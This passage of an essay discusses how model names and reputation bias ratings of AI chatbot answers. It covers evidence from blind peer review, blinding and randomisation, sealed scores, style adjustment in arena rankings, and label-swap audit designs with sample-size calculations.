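Reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who saw names bid for fewer papers and tended to favour those from top institutions. So the two groups may have differed in how keen they were on the papers they got. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that the test can't establish bias, which leaves open whether the conference's reviewers were biased.

*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022) reports a randomised trial at an ecology journal, in which hiding authors' names lowered the average rating. Authors from richer and English-speaking countries fared much better than others when reviewers knew the authors' identities, but about the same when reviewers didn't. Blinding did not change the gap between men and women.

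None of this shows whether names make reviewers more accurate. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* comes closest, with 530 conference submissions that went through both kinds of review. The two sets of ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well. This counts against the use of track records, because reviewers who used them well should have predicted better. The journals may also have known the authors' names, which should have given the unblinded ratings a further advantage. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, but much of that disagreement was noise that blinding doesn't remove.

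*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset and reports one of the smallest effects. It covers more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR, an AI conference with blind review. Some authors had already posted their papers online, where reviewers could find their names. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions whether or not a paper was online, but they rose more steeply when it was. Across the full range of prestige, the extra rise was between 0.06 and 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The extra rise wasn't significant in the analysis of first authors alone. The comparison is rough because authors chose whether to post their papers and many reviewers presumably never looked for the names.

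Zhao and colleagues also found that reputation mainly affected borderline papers and made little difference to clear rejections and acceptances. If the same is true of AI answers, a model's name should matter most when two answers are nearly equal in quality, as answers from the top models on a leaderboard often are.

### Hidden names, random order and plain text

When the answers already exist, hiding the models' names only requires removing the labels and dropping any answer in which a model identifies itself. However, raters then lose a track record that might have helped them judge claims they can't check. They may also still recognise a model by its style or other clues. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, note the same difficulty with research papers, which can contain subtle signs of who wrote them.

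An organiser can check the blinding by asking raters, after they vote, which model they think wrote each answer. But a rater who guesses "Claude" because the answer was good hasn't necessarily recognised the model.

Blinding should also be compulsory. Some journals let authors choose whether to hide their names. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, authors from richer and English-speaking countries, who benefit from being identified, are the least likely to choose anonymity. A famous AI company would have the same reason to prefer a test that shows raters its name.

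Randomising the order in which answers appear takes almost no effort. It addresses position bias and stops one model from always following a weak rival in a long session, but it does not control for style. The developers of AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline's, randomised the order from the start. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), they left length and style uncontrolled because people had preferences similar to the judging model's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, companies had a reason to exploit those preferences, and a later version added a correction for length.

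Another remedy is to give all answers the same format. Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked five models for concise answers in plain text, removed identifying marks where possible, shuffled the answers separately for each judge and gave the judges a common rubric. A shared format removes the most visible parts of a model's house style, but it also removes tables from answers that need them, and Khan acknowledges that it may favour some models. Word choice remains, and software can identify most models from that alone. The judges were the same five models, each ranking its own answer along with the others, so self-preference could still affect the result.

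### Sealed scores and rubrics

Hiding a model's name helps only if raters can't change their scores after learning the name. Arena closes the vote before it reveals the names, but outsiders have to trust that the site works as described. Alongside their experiment on automated judges, Pardasani and Singh propose a way to check that scores were fixed before names were revealed.

The judge first scores the answer. Software combines the score with a random secret, called a salt, and computes a hash, a code that is easy to produce but practically impossible to reverse. The judge publishes the hash and only then learns the model's name. The judge then publishes the score and the salt, so anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the score hasn't changed. The salt keeps the score hidden until then, because without it anyone could quickly hash all 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and see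 which one matches.

The record proves that the score existed before the official reveal, but not that the judge didn't already know the name. In the proposed system, the judge's own software withholds the name, so outsiders have to trust that software. Pardasani and Singh store the hashes on a blockchain, but a public log with reliable timestamps would probably work as well and be simpler.

Sealing scores before revealing names may matter less for human raters than expected. After Tomkins and colleagues revealed the authors to the blinded reviewers, those reviewers changed 41 of roughly 1,000 scores. Reviewers who had seen the names all along changed 32. People may dislike revising a score they have already defended in writing, so the result may not hold for quick ratings such as a thumbs-up.

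Rubrics break a judgment into smaller questions. They help most when the rater can check the answers, such as whether the code runs, because clear evidence leaves little room for a model's name to influence the rating. Rubrics that ask for impressions offer little protection. The reviewers of Smith's paper answered six such questions and were still influenced by reputation. A strict rubric may also leave out qualities that users value but nobody can easily check, such as whether an answer is pleasant to read.

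Morabito and colleagues suggest sorting the parts of an evaluation by how much room each leaves for expectations. In their experiment, the description changed people's behaviour most on the open-ended task of inventing funny phrases. However, that task always came last, so the effect might have been largest there because it grew with time rather than because the task was open-ended.

### Asking raters what they expect

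When the model's name has to stay visible, Morabito and colleagues propose asking each rater a few questions before the session to record what they expect. The questions take little time, but they may make raters think harder about the brand than they otherwise would.

Raters' stated expectations are hard to use because people generally expect more from better models. An analyst who removes everything that correlates with expectations therefore also removes some real differences in quality. It is safer to compare people who rated the same model but expected different things. If those who expected 80 gave it 74 and those who expected 60 gave it 70, each extra point of expectation went with 0.2 points of rating. Expectations may not have caused even that difference, because enthusiasts tend to expect more of every model and to score every model higher. Asking each person about several models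 would help to separate general enthusiasm from a belief about one company.

### Adjusting for style

Arena and other sites also try to correct votes after they come in. To adjust for length and formatting, Arena adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With a single feature x, such as the number of lists, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB + β(xA − xB))))

The fit uses all the votes to estimate β, the feature's effect on voters. The adjusted strengths then predict how A would do against B if their answers had the same formatting.

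The choice of features to adjust for can change a ranking substantially. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emotional tone and emoji to the adjustment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long the answer took to load. In *RSI Arena* (2026), controlling for style narrowed the spread between ten models from 365 rating points to 208.

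The missing 157 points may reflect better answers rather than bias. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a difference of about 0.41 in log-odds. A's answers contain one more unit of formatting, and the formatting coefficient β is 0.3. Adjusting for formatting leaves a difference of 0.11, so A would win only about 53% of votes between answers with equal formatting. If voters liked A's lists only because they looked tidy, 53% is the fairer figure. But if the lists clearly set out steps that A has worked out, they are part of what makes its answers better, and the adjustment removes most of a lead that reflects real quality.

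Votes look the same whether adjusting the ratings removes a bias or a sign of quality, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out about a French arena. The change in a model's rating after adjustment there had a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily the model formatted its answers. This shows that the adjustment worked as designed, but not which of the two it removed.

To find out whether lists help readers understand an answer, researchers could show one group the answer with its lists and another group the same answer in plain paragraphs, then test how much each group understood. If the lists improve understanding, an arena shouldn't subtract their effect from its scores.

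Style adjustment might weaken a reputation effect that works through recognisable formatting, but it can't remove one that works through a visible name. An analyst can't fix this by adding a term for the name to the formula. Every answer by a model carries the same name, so the analyst can't separate the name's effect on the model's score from the effect of the model's strength.

### When agreement is worth little

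In some quality checks, a second or third person reviews a label, which is accepted once enough reviewers agree that it is right. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens when the reviewers, whether people or models, share a bias.

Suppose a labeller prefers a famous company's answer, and this label has a 50% chance of being right. A fair judge approves a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. But there is a 50% chance that every available judge favours the company, in which case each approves this label 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong.

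Someone who ignores the possible bias multiplies the odds by four after each approval. They are 94% sure that the label is right after two approvals and 99.9% sure after five. Someone who allows for the bias is 65% sure after two approvals and never gets above 67%, however many judges of this kind they ask. Repeated agreement makes it very unlikely that the label is wrong and the judges are fair, but it can't distinguish a right label from a wrong one that everybody likes.

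Yang and colleagues track both possibilities together and use them to decide whether to accept a label, ask for another check or get a new label. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, their method reduced the expected loss from mistakes and checking by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with tracking the two possibilities separately. It also needs initial estimates of how common and how strong the bias is, which hardly anyone has for reputation. An easier response is to ask a judge who hasn't seen the name.

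### When the name should stay

Morabito and colleagues include satisfaction surveys among the ratings that need either blinding or a measure of expectations, which seems too strong. A company that asks whether customers trust its assistant wants to know about the assistant as they experience it, with its name and history, so hiding the name would remove part of what the survey is meant to measure. The same is true when an employer wants to know whether staff will use a tool, since they may avoid one with a bad reputation even if it works well.

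A satisfaction survey can mislead when someone reports its result as a measure of the model. If satisfaction rises after an update, the cause may be better answers or a good launch event. Running a small blind comparison alongside the survey would help to tell these apart. The company could then use the survey to track satisfaction and the comparison to assess the answers.

### A label-swap audit

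The most direct test for a label effect in comparisons randomly splits raters into two groups and shows both groups the same pairs of answers. In one group, answer A carries the stronger name and answer B the weaker one, and in the other group the names are swapped. The site also randomises which answer appears on the left, separately from the names.

The audit compares how often the two groups choose A. If names make no difference, the two rates should differ only by chance, however good or bad A is. The design therefore needs no measure of quality, and it avoids the problem that Stelmakh and colleagues found in the conference study.

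Suppose the contest is even, and the stronger name gives its answer an advantage of 0.2 in log-odds. A then wins about 55% of votes under the stronger name and 45% under the weaker one. The number of votes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figure 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

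| Comparison | A's share in each group | Votes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Names swapped, even contest | 55% and 45% | 390 |
| Names shown against names hidden | 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| Names swapped, half the effect | 52.5% and 47.5% | 1,560 |
| Names swapped, A clearly better | 83.0% and 76.6% | 610 |

Swapping the names is efficient because it pushes the two groups' votes in opposite directions. The gap between the groups is twice as large as it would be if one group saw no names, so the audit needs a quarter of the votes. The last row has the same advantage of 0.2 as the first, but A would win 80% of votes without names. Close pairs are the better choice because they need fewer votes to detect the same advantage.

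Swapping the names can't show whether the strong name helps or the weak one hurts. Huber and colleagues found that both happened, but they could tell only because they included a group that saw no name. An audit could start with the swap and add the much larger no-name group if the swap shows an effect.

Taking both answers from the same third model avoids giving either label a better fit. If Claude wrote one answer and ChatGPT the other, half of the raters would see the right names and half would see them reversed, and regular users might notice the mismatch. The test should include dozens of pairs, because the effect of a name may depend on the text, as it did with Popov's automated judges.

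These figures assume that each vote comes from a different person. In practice, it is cheaper to have each rater vote several times, but someone who distrusts a company will probably hold it against every answer with that name. Ten votes from that person carry less information than one vote from each of ten people. If each rater casts m votes, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number of votes grows by a factor of

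1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each rater casts ten votes and the correlation between one rater's votes is 0.1, the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1.9. Each group then needs about 740 votes instead of 390, but these come from only 74 raters rather than 390, which may still be worthwhile. Collecting 390 votes from 39 people and analysing them as independent produces false positives more often than the stated 5%. Stelmakh and colleagues object for the same reason to treating several reviews by one reviewer as separate evidence.

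Researchers can also swap the names within each rater's session, so that A has the stronger name in some pairs and the weaker one in others. This cancels out much of the difference between raters, but it may make the purpose of the study obvious. Tomkins and colleagues rejected a similar plan to show each reviewer some papers with names and some without, partly because reviewers might compare the two sets.

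The audit also involves lying to people about real products. Raters should learn the truth afterwards, because otherwise they may keep believing that a company's model wrote something foolish, and choose or recommend products on that basis. Morabito and colleagues explained their false descriptions at the end of the study. Huber, Inoua and colleagues debriefed everyone who had sent in a report, according to *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, an abstract about the same experiment. The votes shouldn't count towards a public ranking or go into training data, since the false names could harm a real company's score.

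Tomkins and colleagues followed a stricter rule and did not lie to any participant. They therefore compared true names with hidden ones, a design that needs four times as many votes, according to the table. Huber and colleagues were able to compare two names without using a false one, because Smith and Inoua had written the paper together, although leaving one out was not full disclosure. A similar design might work for an assistant that a little-known company has built on a famous company's model, because its answers could truthfully be labelled with either name.

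### A test for slow updating

A label-swap audit measures the effect of a model's name on ratings at one moment. Researchers can test whether ratings lag behind changes in quality only if the quality of the outputs changes while the name stays the same.

Paid volunteers could rate an assistant's answers over several weeks. One group would see the assistant's name, and another would see the same answers unlabeled and mixed with those of other models. Halfway through, the researchers would replace the model behind the name with a better one. Two more groups, one that sees the name and one that doesn't, would rate the old model throughout to check whether people become harder to please over time.

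Suppose the named group scores the assistant 62 before the change and the blinded group scores it 60. Just after the change, the scores are 70 and 80. Seeing the name raised the score by 2 points before the change and lowered it by 10 after. If the named group's scores catch up over the following weeks, those raters were slow to adjust to the change. If the name had only made raters more generous, the named group would have scored the assistant 2 points higher both before and after the change.

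A lag still isn't proof of a mistake, because slow revision is sometimes correct under the Bayesian standard. For example, raters might start with a prior of 60, with σ² equal to τ², and see 20 answers that also average 60. They then see four answers from the new model, which average 80.

| What the rater assumes | Correct estimate of the model after four new answers |
|---|---|
| The model is the same as before | 63.2 |
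| A new model has arrived, and the name is only a rough guide to it | 76 |
| The reputation says nothing about the new model | 80 |

Raters who have no reason to suspect a change are right to adjust slowly, because four good answers after 20 mediocre ones look like luck. A hidden change alone therefore can't show underreaction. The experiment needs another named group that is told the model has been replaced, but not whether the new one is better. If that group gives 66 when the standard is 76, it is giving the old reputation too much weight. If it gives 76 while the uninformed group stays at 63, the uninformed group lags because it doesn't know about the replacement, and a clear announcement would fix that.

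Researchers can estimate σ² from how much blinded scores vary between answers by the same model. Estimating τ² is harder because it depends on how well a company's past record predicts its next model. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a company and showing raters the scores of its earlier models, so that everyone starts with the same known record. This would test how well raters revise their opinion of a company, though perhaps not an opinion they have held for years.

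The question must also specify whether raters are judging one answer or the whole assistant, because how quickly ratings should change differs between the two. Each session could include both questions, and the previous-rating regression could then show whether the last answer still influences the next score.

Some volunteers should get a worse model instead of a better one, so that the experiment measures how people respond to both decline and improvement. Football voters dropped the best teams too far after a loss and moved low-ranked teams up too little after a win, so people may abandon a good reputation faster than they forgive a bad one.
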